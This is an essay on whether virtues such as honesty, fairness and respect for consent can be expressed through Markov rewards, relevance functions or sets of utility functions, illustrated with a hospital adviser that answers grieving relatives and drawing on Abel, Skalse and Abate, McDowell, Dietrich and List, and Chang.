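Suppose families in two wards, north and south, ask the adviser for visits after hours. The adviser can allow a visit (action a) or bar it (action b). There are good reasons both to allow and to bar these visits, so either rule would be fair if it applied to both wards, but it would be unfair to allow visits in one ward and bar them in the other. The next request is equally likely to come from either ward, so the transitions do not depend on the action. The designer wants the policies "always a" and "always b" to be optimal and the two inconsistent policies to be suboptimal.

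No Markov reward can make always allowing visits and always barring them both optimal without also making it optimal to treat the wards differently. A decision has no effect on later requests, so an optimal policy takes the action with the highest expected reward in each ward. If both consistent policies are optimal, allowing and barring must each be a best action in both wards. The two actions therefore tie in each ward, and a policy that allows visits in one ward and bars them in the other is also optimal.

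A little algebra shows something stronger. Let n and m be the discounted numbers of requests that the adviser can expect from the north and south wards, which are the same for every policy. Writing the action in the north ward first,

V(a, b) = n × R(north, a) + m × R(south, b)

and similarly for the other three policies. Adding them in pairs gives

V(a, b) + V(b, a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b)

The two inconsistent policies have the same total score as the two consistent ones, so the inconsistent policies can't both score lower than both consistent ones. This is true even if the designer lets one consistent policy score slightly less than the other.

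Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the mirror image of this case, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the general rule. A Markov reward can permit several actions in a state, but it can't make what is permitted in one state depend on what the agent does in another. It also can't make a random choice the only optimal policy. When two patients have equal claims to one dose, a fair doctor may insist on choosing at random. But if choosing at random is optimal, then so is always giving the dose to Ann. (The designer can avoid this by making the coin toss a separate action with its own reward.)

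The designer could also pick one of the two visiting rules. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal, by giving 0 for the action that the policy takes and −1 for any other. Like Portmore's method for utility functions, this construction requires the designer to know the right act in every state beforehand. Picking one rule also removes the freedom to differ that Hursthouse allows virtuous people. The two-ward case shows that a Markov reward can't leave the choice of rule open while still requiring the adviser to stick to whichever rule it chooses.

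### Finding a reward where one exists

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who uses rewards to convey a task to a learning agent. The designer may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. The rankings can leave some items unranked. For each definition, they prove that there is some task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express.

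They also give an algorithm that finds a reward if there is one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often the agent would expect to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards and added up.
2. List the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
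3. Search for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.
4. If ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving its choice in one state at a time, and if it starts with an unacceptable policy, it must pass through the fringe on the way. In the two-ward case, the fringe consists of the two inconsistent policies. Step 3 requires the sum of their values to be at least 2ε lower than the sum for the consistent policies. The two sums are equal, so ε can't be positive and the algorithm correctly reports failure.

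Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no reward function that could express them, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies aren't moral codes, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a designer would have this problem. Still, the trend fits the two wards, where the acceptable policies differ in every state.

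### Situations that never arise

Another counterexample in the same paper bears more directly on character. A policy includes what the agent would do in states it never reaches. Suppose relatives can always read the hospital's records, and two advisers differ only in that one would lie if the records were secret. Because the records are never secret, the two advisers have the same value under every reward function.

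Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis. They define goals as preferences over histories, and the two advisers produce the same histories, so a goal can't favour one adviser over the other. That is reasonable for most engineering goals. But a virtue is a disposition, and honesty, as people understand it, depends largely on what someone would say if nobody could check. The designer can narrow the gap by including some cases with secret records in training and rewarding the truth in those cases, which separates the two advisers. This only covers the situations somebody thought to include.

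### Several values, and risk

Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies, including the bad ones, as the designer would. Making the right policy optimal is not enough, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward of 0 or −1 does poorly on this test because it deducts as much for a clumsy phrase as for a lie.

Their first theorem is about a designer who has several reward functions, such as one for honesty and one for kindness, and a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if it is the ranking given by some weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes:

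- putting honesty first and using kindness only to break ties;
- judging a policy by its lower total;
- maximising kindness once honesty reaches a threshold.

Some of these rules fit an honest person worse than a weighted sum does. The blunt truth scored 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the comforting lie scored 1 and 8. An adviser that tosses a coin between them averages 5 for honesty and 5.5 for kindness. A rule that judges advisers by their lower average gives this one 5 and gives 3 to an adviser that always tells the blunt truth, so it ranks the adviser that lies half the time higher. With equal weights, the weighted sum ranks the blunt adviser higher, by 6 to 5.25.

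A threshold has a similar fault. If average honesty must be at least 5, an adviser that normally tells the gentle truth (8 for honesty, 7 for kindness) can lie in three cases out of seven to gain a little kindness and still meet the threshold. Both rules fail because they apply to averages, whereas an honest person cares about being honest in each answer.

Putting truthfulness strictly first is closer to how some honest people behave. A Markov reward can reproduce this behaviour, though not the whole ranking of policies. If kindness adds between 0 and 10 to the reward per answer and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward for any sequence of answers is at most 100. A penalty of more than 100 for each lie then makes every optimal policy truthful, as long as a truthful answer is always available. The reward goes wrong only in ranking policies that have some chance of lying,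 which is the same problem that absolute prohibitions have with the continuity axiom.

The second theorem concerns caution. In expected utility theory, a cautious agent's utility rises more and more slowly as its total reward grows, as a logarithm does. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can make an agent cautious in this way about the total of another Markov reward. This is because, if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, the totals of one are the totals of the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a fixed amount.

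Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive, so it has to remember the first one. It would be odd to call this prudence, since the agent sometimes gives up a point just to make its total predictable. But taking turns, which is part of fairness, also depends on the past. If two patients share one physiotherapy slot a day, a fair adviser gives it to whoever has had fewer slots, which it can't do if the state leaves out the earlier ones.

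### Leaving someone able to refuse

Skalse and Abate's third class consists of "modal" tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does.

Consent has the same structure. Suppose the adviser asks the daughter whether the hospital may keep a sample of her father's tissue, and she is certain to say yes. One hospital would have respected a refusal, while another would have kept the sample anyway. In both cases the adviser asks, she agrees and the hospital keeps the sample, so the events are the same. But in the second hospital her answer made no difference, and a respectful person would not want to ask for her consent on those terms.

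A Markov reward gives the same total in both hospitals because the same steps occur, so it can't rank asking above not asking in the first and below it in the second. If the daughter sometimes refused, a penalty for overriding her would distinguish the two hospitals. But the penalty never applies to people who always agree, and they may need the protection most.

Skalse and Abate prove this in general form. Some ordinary reward matches a given modal task in any one environment, but no single reward matches it in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. The designer could write a separate reward for each hospital after learning what happens there to people who refuse. Skalse and Abate object that this goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, where an agent should be able to pursue a task in surroundings that nobody has described to it. They sketch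 a method in which the agent also learns how well it could do some other task from each state, and its reward depends on what it learns. Here the other task might be stopping the procedure after a refusal. They leave building and testing the method to future work.

### Giving the agent a memory

Many of these examples invite the reply that the designer has put too little into the state. In the two-ward case, suppose the state also records the adviser's first decision, as "none yet", "allowed" or "barred". Two wards and three possible records make six states. The first decision earns 0 either way. Each later decision earns 0 if it matches the first and −1 if it doesn't. The optimal policies are now exactly those that follow their own precedent, and the adviser is still free to set the precedent. A record of promises does the same for the doctor, and a count of past slots does it for the two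 patients. (Using several rewards at once is another way out, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies.)

Bowling and colleagues show how far this reply goes. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four original axioms are enough. The designer rewards each step by the change it makes to the utility of the history so far:

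r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so every agent with a utility function over histories has a reward function of this kind.

History-based rewards make learning harder because an agent learns what to do in a state by meeting it many times, and a complete history never repeats. With two wards and two decisions, each request has four possible combinations, so there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 requests. This is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

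Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep only the parts of the past that matter. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an algorithm that turns a process with history-dependent rewards, expressed in a suitable language, into an equivalent Markov decision process. A more recent tool, the reward machine, has a finite number of internal states. It reads a label for each event, such as "promise made" or "promise kept", moves from one state to another and issues a reward. *DeepDFA* (2026) explains that the problem becomes Markov again once the agent tracks the machine's state as well as its own surroundings.

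Standard learning algorithms then work, but reward machines have their own limits. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the usual kind can't capture noisy rewards, because it gives one fixed number for each move. In the paper's mining example, the payoff varies with the purity of the ore and with the market, so the paper's machines give probability distributions instead. A daughter's reaction to a kept promise would vary too. A reward machine also needs something to detect and label events. Labelling a promise can be hard, because some people mean "I'll see what I can do" as a promise and others mean it as a polite refusal.

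The choice of state matters just as much when a system learns its reward from people's judgements. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning rewards this way fit a single Markov reward. Suppose people approve of giving the dose to whoever was promised it, and the promise goes to Ann half the time and to Ben half the time. If the data leave out the promises, the fitted reward will be the same whether Ann or Ben gets the dose. For a chatbot, the state usually includes the whole conversation, so it covers any promise made earlier in it. But if each family talks to the adviser in a separate conversation, neither conversation shows how the adviser treated the other family.

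### Gaps in the state and gaps in virtue

Adding a record of past events to the state would let a Markov reward express promise-keeping, gratitude, turn-taking and respect for precedent. These are central to being a good person, but a Markov reward fails to express them only because the state leaves out that history, which is no evidence that virtue can't be rewarded.

Respect and honesty depend partly on what would happen in other circumstances, which a record of past events doesn't show. The record doesn't show whether someone who consented could have refused, or whether an adviser would lie if the records were secret. A designer who understands the setting can still write a suitable reward for it, so the limit is on how well one reward carries over to new settings. This matters more for character than for most tasks, because we expect a respectful person to stay respectful in an unfamiliar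 hospital.

Even when memory helps, someone has to judge what the agent should remember. The reward for following precedent would lead the adviser to repeat a mistaken first decision for ever, whereas a fair person would change the rule and apologise to the family she had wrongly turned away. The designer could add "the first decision was a mistake" to the state, but only after someone had recognised the mistake. Someone also has to decide whether two cases are alike before the reward can apply, and Aristotle would leave that decision to perception. For example, if a visitor to the north ward has flu and the patients there have weak immune systems, it is consistent to bar her and still allow a visit in the south ward.

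## Does a virtuous person weigh considerations or see some as irrelevant?

Suppose two nurses tell a grieving daughter, gently and in the same words, that her father did not die peacefully. The first nurse badly wanted to lie and had to remind herself that the daughter had a right to know. The second never considered lying. An objective that scores only the answer gives both nurses the same score, but Aristotle would say they differ in character. He distinguishes the temperate person, who has no desire for the wrong pleasures, from the self-controlled or "continent" person, who has the desire and resists it. He applies this distinction to bodily pleasures such as food and drink, but modern virtue ethicists extend it to the other virtues. On their view, the first nurse shows self-control and the second shows honesty.

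### Silencing

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that the difference between virtuous and self-controlled people disappears if virtuous people decide by weighing reasons. A soldier might weigh the danger of staying at his post against the reasons to stay, and find the reasons to stay stronger. If he gives the danger some weight, we may as well suppose that he feels an inclination to run of matching strength. He then looks just like a self-controlled person who keeps his fear in proportion.

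McDowell argues that the courageous soldier doesn't weigh the danger of staying at all. He values his life and knows he may lose it, but he doesn't see the risk as any reason to leave. The requirement to stay "silences" the danger, so the danger stops counting as a reason in this situation.

This fits McDowell's wider account of virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person sees that a situation calls for kindness, and seeing this is her whole reason for acting. A self-controlled person sees roughly the same situation, but a contrary desire clouds her view of it. On this account, the second nurse sees the situation more clearly than the first and does not need stronger willpower.

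*Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022) quotes an earlier paper in which McDowell says that virtuous people do not weigh the demands of virtue against other reasons, "not even on a scale which always tips on their side". McDowell limits silencing to cases where virtue clearly requires a particular act, so a weak moral reason doesn't silence everything else. If virtue leaves two truthful wordings open, the nurse can weigh them in the ordinary way. A formal version of silencing therefore has to stop counting the daughter's comfort as a reason to lie to her, but still count it as a reason to choose gentle words.

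### Excluded reasons and superfluous thoughts

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz introduced a similar idea, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose the hospital orders its staff to answer relatives truthfully, even when they think a lie would be more comforting. The order gives a nurse a reason to tell the truth and a further reason not to act on her own view of what would comfort the relatives. But for Raz, an excluded reason keeps its strength even though the nurse shouldn't act on it. The first nurse could obey the order fully while longing to lie, so exclusion, unlike McDowell's silencing, is compatible with mere self-control.

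Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" concerns the reasons in favour of an act. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, the second thought is superfluous. She might reasonably hope that the first was enough. Similarly, an adviser that weighs the merits of lying before each truthful answer has one thought too many, even if it always decides to tell the truth. The complaint is weaker against software, though. A husband owes his wife a certain kind of devotion, while the daughter may not mind what a hospital's computer calculates as long as it never deceives her.

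### Large weights and strict priorities

The simplest way to imitate silencing is to give honesty an enormous weight. Suppose a point of honesty counts for 1,000 times as much as a point of kindness. With the scores used earlier, the comforting lie totals 1,008 and the gentle truth 8,007, so the truth scores far higher in a single conversation. But suppose the adviser drafts one public statement after a hospital fire, and the adviser's designer counts honesty once and adds up kindness over all the readers. The lie is a point kinder to each reader and loses 7,000 points for dishonesty, so it scores higher than the truth once there are more than 7,000 readers. A larger weight on honesty would raise that threshold but not remove it.

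The weight also makes the adviser tactless. The blunt truth is one point more honest than the gentle truth, so it scores higher, with a total of 9,003.

Some learning algorithms use strict priority orders. An order that compares answers on honesty and uses kindness only to break ties solves the first problem, because no number of readers can make up for a lie. But it makes the second problem worse. The blunt truth would win with a lead of a hundredth of a point in honesty, even if the gentle truth were a thousand points kinder. Since exact ties are rare, kindness would hardly ever affect the answer, even in the choice of words, where it ought to matter most. A strict priority order is also very close to the scale that McDowell rejects, which always tips the same way.

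The designer could repair the order by having the adviser choose the kindest answer among those that score at least 7 for honesty. The adviser then picks the gentle truth. Because the threshold applies to each answer separately, the adviser can't make up for an occasional lie with a good average. But suppose the daughter is writing a short story and asks for a last line about a man who dies in his sleep. The line is false of her father but deceives nobody, yet it fails the threshold if the adviser scores it for factual accuracy. So the designer still needs a way to specify when the honesty score matters.

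### Cancelling a reason

Default logic is a formal system for rules that normally hold but have exceptions, such as "birds fly". The philosopher John Horty uses it to model reasons. Each rule, or default, links a consideration to a conclusion, and some defaults take priority over others. The adviser might have three:

1. If an answer would comfort the daughter, give it.
2. If an answer would deceive her, don't give it.
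3. If she is asking for the facts, disregard rule 1.

If the adviser had only the first two rules, with priority for the second, the comfort of a lie would still be a reason to lie, but the second rule would override it. The third rule removes the first before the two are compared, so comfort is no longer a reason. A weight can't express this difference between an overridden reason and a consideration that isn't a reason. Horty uses cancelled rules to model Raz's exclusionary reasons, but because a cancelled rule supplies no reason, it seems closer to McDowell's silencing.

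As written, the third rule goes too far, because it also removes comfort as a reason for gentle wording. The designer has to split the first rule into "comfort her by choosing gentle words" and "comfort her by giving her a false belief", and cancel only the second. The logic then gives the right answer, but only because somebody noticed the distinction. It would need more rules for a daughter who says "just tell me he was all right", since she may or may not be asking for the facts. McDowell doubts that any set of rules could cover every such case.

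### The relevance function

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory with two parameters, one for which properties of the options matter in each context and one for how they matter. They begin with the theory's verdicts, given by a "rightness function" R that maps each context K to the set R(K) of permissible options within the set [K] of available ones. If R(K) is empty, the agent faces a moral dilemma, which a utility function can't represent.

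A property can depend on three things:

- An *option property* depends only on the option. "Is gently worded" is an example.
- A *context property* depends only on the situation, as "the daughter is asking what happened" does.
- A *relational property* depends on both. "He died peacefully" deceives the daughter if she is asking what happened, but not if she wants a last line for her story.

The two parameters together form a "reasons structure". The relevance function N gives, for each context K, the set N(K) of properties that matter there. The weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties, and S ⊵ T means that S outweighs T or ties with it. To apply the structure, we list all the properties of each option x and keep only those in N(K). Call the result N(x, K). Then

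R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option. The one constraint on N is that if two contexts share all their context properties, the same properties must matter in both. The weighing relation stays the same across contexts, but it may leave some sets of properties uncompared and may even contain cycles.

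Three properties are enough for the adviser's case: "gentle" (the wording is gentle), "peaceful" (the answer describes a peaceful death) and "deceives" (the answer deceives the daughter). When the daughter asks what happened, only "gentle" and "deceives" matter.

| Option | All its properties | Properties that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | none | none |
| Gentle truth | gentle | gentle |
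| Comforting lie | gentle, peaceful, deceives | gentle, deceives |

If the weighing relation ranks {gentle} above the empty set, and the empty set above {gentle, deceives}, only the gentle truth is permissible. The description of a peaceful death plays no part in the comparison, however soothing it is. When the daughter wants a line for her story, "gentle" and "peaceful" matter. The sentence that was a lie now deceives nobody, and it becomes the best choice if {gentle, peaceful} ranks above {gentle}. Gentleness therefore counts in both contexts but the description of a peaceful death counts only in the second, a result that neither the enormous weight nor the strict priority order could produce.

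Which considerations are relevant can also depend on the agent and the available options. Suppose a fault forces the adviser to send one of two false messages, one comforting and one cruel. A decent person would send the comforting one. The relevance function can allow for this by treating "peaceful" as relevant again when no honest answer is available.

### Which theories have this form?

A set of properties S is "sometimes choice-worthy" in the presence of a set T if, in some context, an option with the properties S is right while an option with the properties T is available. Dietrich and List prove that a moral theory has a reasons structure if and only if an option is right whenever its set of properties is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of each available option's set.

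A theory that required telling the truth on Mondays and lying on Tuesdays would fail if the day of the week isn't on the list of properties that may matter. Under this theory, telling the truth is right on Monday, when lying is also an option. Nothing on the list is different on Tuesday, so telling the truth must be right then too, but the theory requires lying.

The condition excludes very little else. It allows Sen's rule of politeness, a rule against killing that applies only to one's own acts, and the 80 per cent rule that breaks Brown's dominance condition. It allows all three because relational properties, such as "is the last apple", can matter.

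If the list includes every conceivable property, such as "being this answer on this occasion", then every theory meets the condition, and the representation is as trivial as a utility function over outcomes that can be redescribed without limit. Dietrich and List therefore want to exclude such artificial properties.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

In this framework, a theory consists of a relevance function and a weighing relation, so two theories can differ and still agree on every verdict. A second adviser might treat all three properties as relevant in every context, and rank {gentle, peaceful} above {gentle}, {gentle} above the empty set, and the empty set above {gentle, peaceful, deceives}. Like the first, it would tell the daughter the gentle truth when she asks what happened and suggest the peaceful line for her story.

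The second adviser reaches the same answer by weighing considerations. Whenever the daughter asks what happened, it counts the peaceful description in the lie's favour, but the deception outweighs it. It resembles the nurse who wanted to lie and resisted, while the first adviser resembles the nurse who never considered lying. If we asked both advisers to compare two lies, the second could rank the more comforting one higher, but the first would call it a tie. Their choices wouldn't show this difference, because neither would tell either lie while an honest answer was available.

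The example illustrates a general result. Dietrich and List prove that for any theory in which the relevant properties vary with the context, there is another that gives the same verdicts and in which the same properties are relevant in every context. The second theory may have to use relational properties such as "deceives". So no record of an agent's choices, however long, can establish that the agent treats a consideration as irrelevant rather than outweighed. A designer who fits an objective to virtuous people's choices alone has no grounds to prefer an objective that makes some considerations irrelevant to one that lets them be outweighed, or the reverse.

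Evidence about what people notice, hesitate over and find tempting might also help. One approach to alignment records people's values as what they attend to when they choose. Such a record is closer to a relevance function than a ranking is. Even so, a reasons structure sets out how a theory explains its verdicts, and someone who accepts the theory may not think in those steps.

### What good people regret

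McDowell claims that a silenced consideration gives a virtuous person no reason to act, and also that whatever she gives up for the sake of virtue is no genuine loss to her. Many philosophers find this second claim inhuman, including some who like the rest of his view. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, counts Hursthouse among them. Hursthouse stresses that even a good decision can leave a moral remainder, such as regret or a duty to apologise or make amends.

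Vigani quotes an example from Jeffrey Seidman in which a shopkeeper can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly. If losing the shop were no loss, it would be hard to understand why he fought so hard to keep it. Seidman grants that dishonesty would be worse, but "the lesser of two losses is still a loss". Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that acting virtuously can involve a loss and that a wise person recognises it. In an example of hers that Haug reports, a loyal son turns down an attractive job to care for an ailing parent. Baxley thinks his career still gives him a reason to take the job, and that his duty to his parent outweighs this reason without silencing it.

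Vigani replies that silencing applies only to reasoning about what to do. An honest shopkeeper can mourn his shop and be angry at the recession or the corrupt developer who ruined him. His grief doesn't give him a reason to cheat, and it isn't evidence that he saw one. This seems right about ordinary cases. People who would never abandon a sick parent can be miserable about the career they missed without once thinking of leaving.

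Haug doubts that this position is stable. He uses a case from Marcia Baron, in which a man at the scene of an accident must leave his wife in pain, though in no danger, to save a stranger who would otherwise die. Haug argues that the wife's suffering can't be a genuine cost if nothing is lost, yet Vigani's defence of McDowell needs both claims. He accepts that the cost is genuine and gives up silencing. But he thinks critics such as Baxley must then accept that virtue and self-control differ only in degree, because once the husband can rightly see and lament the value of going to his wife first, there is no principled reason why he can't also feel drawn to do it.

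The charge of inconsistency is fair against McDowell's strongest statements about loss, but it doesn't defeat a more modest version of silencing. In Dietrich and List's terms, "peaceful" is no longer in N(K) when the daughter asks what happened, but it is still a property of the lie. A designer could add a second relevance function for what to regret, and the mathematics allows the two functions to pick out different properties. The adviser could then acknowledge that the truth is hard to hear without treating this as a reason to lie.

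Haug's point about temptation is harder to answer for human beings. He claims that regret and temptation are strongly connected in people, though not that regret must bring temptation. If so, the second nurse is rarer than McDowell suggests, and most good people are a little like the first. An artificial adviser need not have this connection, so the argument leaves open whether one could recognise what is lost by acting well without feeling any temptation.

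### How an agent comes to see what matters

A relevance function can represent the fact that the comfort of a lie doesn't count when the daughter asks what happened. It doesn't explain why, or how an agent could learn this. Silencing also doesn't make someone good. Vigani describes a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill in the street. A virtuous passer-by sees a chance to help and returns the bill, while a vicious one sees a chance to get richer and keeps it. The thief may be just as single-minded as the helper, and a relevance function on which only money matters is as well formed as any other.

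Vigani explains the difference using what psychologists call subjective construal, a person's interpretation of a situation. People use schemas, mental patterns they already have, to notice, interpret and categorize a situation's features. Which schema a person uses depends on which ones she has, how easily each comes to mind and how well each fits the features she has noticed. The virtuous passer-by's schemas for acquiring things don't include taking other people's property, so she doesn't see the dropped bill as an opportunity. A self-controlled person has mostly the same schemas, but theft has a small place among them, so she feels pulled in both directions. Following Aristotle and McDowell, Vigani attributes these differences to habituation and education.

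Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, thinks desire can explain the same things without a special moral perception. Just as a hungry person's attention goes to ripe strawberries, a kind person's goes to a pedestrian with a broken leg. Both get impatient at delays and feel more strongly when the object is more vivid. Since desire already explains the hungry person's behavior, he argues, it is simpler to use it to explain the kind person's as well. He explains silencing by the fact that people don't weigh things they know they won't get. On this account, the second nurse leaves the comfort of lying out of her deliberation because she knows she isn't going to lie.

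If Sinhababu is right, an agent moved entirely by desires of different strengths could still silence considerations. That would encourage designers who train systems with rewards, because silencing might develop without anyone writing a relevance function. But desires can direct attention to the wrong things as reliably as to the right ones, so stable desires alone don't explain why the nurse attends to the right things.

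The formal constraint on N doesn't settle this either. It requires the same properties to matter in contexts that are alike. An adviser that took relatives' distress into account only when the patient had private insurance would satisfy it, because having insurance makes the context different. To rule this adviser out, someone has to recognise that insurance is irrelevant to how gently to break bad news.

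## Can the virtues be measured on a common scale?

Once a nurse has seen which considerations matter, she may still have to choose between them. Dietrich and List's weighing relation can leave some sets of considerations uncompared, but a weighted sum compares them all because it puts every consideration on one scale. Many virtue ethicists deny that the virtues share such a scale, though at least one philosopher has based a virtue ethics on weighted sums.

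### Values without a common measure

The denial of a common scale goes back to Aristotle. The philosopher David Wiggins notes that Aristotle denies in the *Eudemian Ethics* that knowledge and money have a common measure. Wiggins also finds no sign in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Aristotle thought one measure could capture all the value of what is noble, useful and pleasant. Aristotle does think that good people aim at flourishing. But on Wiggins's reading, this commits him only to saying that someone who has to act can see which course is better from the point of view of flourishing, without measuring amounts of it.

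Martha Nussbaum defends a similar reading in her essay "The Discernment of Perception". Aristotle says that practical wisdom is not scientific understanding. Nussbaum takes him to mean that making practical choice more scientific would make it worse, because people find the right choice through what he calls perception.

A common scale would also affect how people feel. *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (Nussbaum and Hursthouse, 1984) discusses Plato's belief that values are commensurable. Nussbaum thinks that taking this belief seriously would "transform our passions as well as our decision-making". The nurse who longed to tell the daughter a comforting lie, for example, believed that the truth was better. If comfort and honesty were amounts of one thing, the lie would offer only less of what the truth offered, and longing for it would be like longing for a £5 note when someone is holding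 out a £10 note. Her temptation makes sense because the lie offers something the truth doesn't.

These arguments deny that values share a common scale, but a utility function needs only a consistent ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes abstract values, such as liberty, from the things that have value, such as a career or an institution. Two values can lack a common scale even though people can rank every pair of careers that involve them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, although apples and oranges differ in kind. If a wise person can always see which course is better, as Wiggins's reading allows, a utility function may fit her choices even though she has never measured anything. The case against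 a common scale counts against utility functions only if there are options she can't rank.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a nurse has a free hour. She can sit with a frightened patient (A), or she can write to a family to explain a mistake in their father's care (B). A is kinder and B is more honest, and she can't say that either is better. Now suppose she could sit with the patient for an hour and five minutes (A+). The argument has five steps.

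1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B, since five more minutes don't settle the matter.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better.

No single utility function can represent this. It must score A above B, below B or equal to B, and if the scores are equal, it must score A+ above B. The axiom that fails is completeness, which requires the nurse to prefer one option or be indifferent between them. Transitivity doesn't fail, since step 4 relies on it.

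One objection is that one of the options is better and the nurse can't tell which. Wang calls this a minority view, and thinks it fails for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still have been hard. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) gives a less dramatic example. The interviewer can't choose between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, and Chang, a philosopher, denies that this makes them equally tasty. His indecision is hard to attribute to ignorance, because nobody has better information about how the two desserts taste to him.

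### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Philosophers who accept the five steps disagree about how A and B are related. Joseph Raz thinks such options are incomparable. On his view, the nurse's reasons rule out worse alternatives, such as spending the hour on the phone to a friend, but they don't rank the visit and the letter, so the nurse simply has to choose.

*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". Besides the small-improvement argument, Chang uses a "chaining" argument. Applied to the nurse, it starts with a minute of half-hearted small talk with the patient, which is clearly worse than writing the letter. The visit then improves in tiny steps, each adding a few seconds or a slightly warmer tone, until it becomes the full hour. If the nurse can compare the letter with the visit at one step, such a small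 change surely can't make comparison impossible at the next. So the nurse can compare the letter even with the full hour, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

This argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The resemblance suggests John Broome's reply that "better than" is vague. The claim that the visit is better than the letter may be neither true nor false, like the claim that a man of medium height is tall.

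Broome argues for this by considering the alternative. Suppose that for some range of visits, it is definitely false that the visit is better than the letter and definitely false that the letter is better than the visit. As visits improve, the range must end, and its border seems to be vague. So for some visit, it is neither true nor false that the visit is better, but still false that the letter is better. Broome thinks this gives the visit the edge, which is enough to make it better. But then it is true that the visit is better, which contradicts the claim that this is neither true nor false. A definite range would therefore need sharp borders, which are hard to believe in, so he concludes that the whole range is vague. The weakest step is the inference from the borderline case to the visit being better, since a critic can deny that such a case gives the visit any edge.

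Chang replies differently in *Human in the Loop!*. She argues that people may always resolve vagueness arbitrarily by making a concept more precise, so if hard choices were merely vague, it would be fine to toss a coin. She thinks the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes a coin toss permissible, although being in a hurry might. Wang, however, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and he seems right about holidays. Sentencing a defendant by coin toss would be outrageous, but the importance of the decision explains why, without a fourth relation.

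### One ranking from many utility functions

A designer can represent the nurse's ranking without settling this dispute. Instead of one utility function, the designer uses a set U of them, and the agent prefers x to y only when they all agree:

x is preferred to y exactly when EU(x) > EU(y) for every u in U.

Suppose any weight on kindness from 0.45 to 0.55 is reasonable, with the rest on honesty. The scores are again invented.

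| Option | Honesty | Kindness | Total at kindness weight 0.45 | Total at kindness weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit (A) | 4 | 8 | 5.80 | 6.20 |
| Longer visit (A+) | 4 | 8.2 | 5.89 | 6.31 |
| Letter (B) | 8 | 4 | 6.20 | 5.80 |

The longer visit ranks above the shorter one at every weight, so the agent prefers it. But the letter ranks above both visits at one end of the range and below both at the other, so the agent has no preference between the letter and either visit. This reproduces the small-improvement pattern. A large enough improvement does create a preference. The agent prefers a visit that scores 9 for kindness to the letter, because that visit ranks higher at every weight in the range.

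Wang proposes building this into AI systems. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury in which each juror has one permissible ranking. The system would contain several reward models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores highest on every model, the system prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent, and if the models rank the options differently, it reports a hard choice. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual exploration and hasn't tested it.

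The disagreement between the models doesn't represent uncertainty about the right weights. A group of ethicists could agree, with complete confidence, that several weightings are permissible and none is uniquely correct. Wang therefore also rejects the simpler method of looking for cases where a system is equally likely to pick either option, because even odds could result from either a tie or missing information.

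Records of people's choices are a poor source for the set. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research should stop treating people's preferences as basic and instead align systems with the norms for a particular role. Wang replies that this doesn't remove the problem, because those norms can also lead to hard choices.

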